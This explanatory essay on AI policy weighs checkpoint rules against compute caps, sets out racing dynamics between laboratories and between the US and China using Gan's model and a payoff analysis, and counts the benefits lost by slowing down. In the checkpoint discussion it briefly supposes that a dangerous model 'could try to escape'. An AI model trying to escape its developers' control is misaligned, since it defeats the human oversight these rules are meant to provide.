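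Some of the necessary work doesn't get faster with better models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that laws, treaties and institutions take time, especially in democracies, and that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Even perfectly aligned AI wouldn't make the United States and China trust each other.

Slowing down also depends on understanding, because somebody has to decide when to stop and when to start again. One of the two kinds of rule that 80,000 Hours compares is a system of checkpoints, under which a company whose model reaches a dangerous level of ability must prove it can control the model before making it more powerful. The delay lasts exactly as long as it needs to, but the rule depends on reliable safety tests. The dangerous model also already exists when the rule applies, so somebody could steal it or it could try to escape.

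The other option is a speed limit, such as a cap on the computing power for each training run that rises slowly over time. This doesn't require anyone to know a model's goals. But companies keep finding ways to get better models from the same computing power, so the limit would gradually weaken. A regulator could use both rules, relying on the speed limit while the tests are poor and shifting towards checkpoints as the tests improve.

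### Rivals who don't slow down

If only one company slows down, its competitors catch up or get further ahead. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A company that pauses for a month currently loses about a month of its lead. If a rival's AI could do all the research without people, the company might lose the equivalent of several months in the same pause.

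Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends his model to three competing laboratories. Each gains from going faster but bears only part of the danger this creates for everyone. In the model, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for the best joint outcome would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

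Under Gan's formula, delaying the end to 69 months would require cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to about 0.06%. The cut has to be this large because computing power keeps growing in the model, so halving the share only delays the end from 18 to 22 months. Nobody in the industry is proposing a cut close to that size, and the result is subject to all the uncertainty in the AI Futures Project's estimates.

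The comparisons between policies may be more useful than the dates. In Gan's model, if only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls by much less than under a common rule. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, still leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe if they continue to race. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

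The laboratories would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability discovery immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Immediate publication is the opposite of MIRI's secrecy. Gan accepts that real companies would publish late and withhold some discoveries, and that foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

Countries have the same difficulty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum roughly score the possible outcomes for two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1 because of the danger, though people who favour racing might give each 2.

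The change is not enough to make restraint the better choice for a country that can't influence its rival. If the rival holds back, racing gives 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it gives 1 instead of 0. Their case therefore relies on countries responding to each other. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back if the first country does, and q the chance that it holds back if the first country races. Holding back has the higher expected score if

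3p > 4q + 1 × (1 − q)

which simplifies to p − q > 1/3. The exact threshold means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the scores only to rank the outcomes. But it shows what somebody who wants one country to go first has to believe, which is that its example, or the threats and agreements that come with it, would change the rival's behaviour a good deal. The condition is easier to meet if racing is more dangerous. If the danger is so great that a race is worse for a country than losing to its rival, the country should hold back even when it knows the rival won't.

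*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If this is right, the United States could start the race it fears by acting as though China were already racing. The paper recommends that the United States work on AI safety alone and with other countries.

If China did try to catch up, there might be little time. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Amodei's "year or two" would use up that whole year unless China slowed down too or chip restrictions held it back for longer.

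### What people would give up

Slower progress also delays the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He knows what such a delay can mean because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

But 80,000 Hours points out that people could keep using current AI if the development of new models slowed, and that businesses and scientists have barely begun to explore what it can do. Gan's scenario would cost more because it moves computing power from customers to safety research. The cheaper learn-then-replay policy gives up only 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years, but about half over the first two. Somebody who is seriously ill might care much more about the loss in the first two years.

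Gan's figures for lost services also leave out the chance that a catastrophe ends them. A rough way to include it is to multiply the value of five years of services by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If full speed carries a 75% risk, it delivers about 25% of the possible value, while the policy that gives up fewer services delivers about 88%. If full speed carries only a 5% risk and the policy reduces it in the same proportion, the figures are about 95% and 96%. So someone with a low estimate of the danger has little to gain or lose from this policy over five years. The case for slowing down gets stronger over a longer period, because a catastrophe would be permanent and the delay is only temporary.
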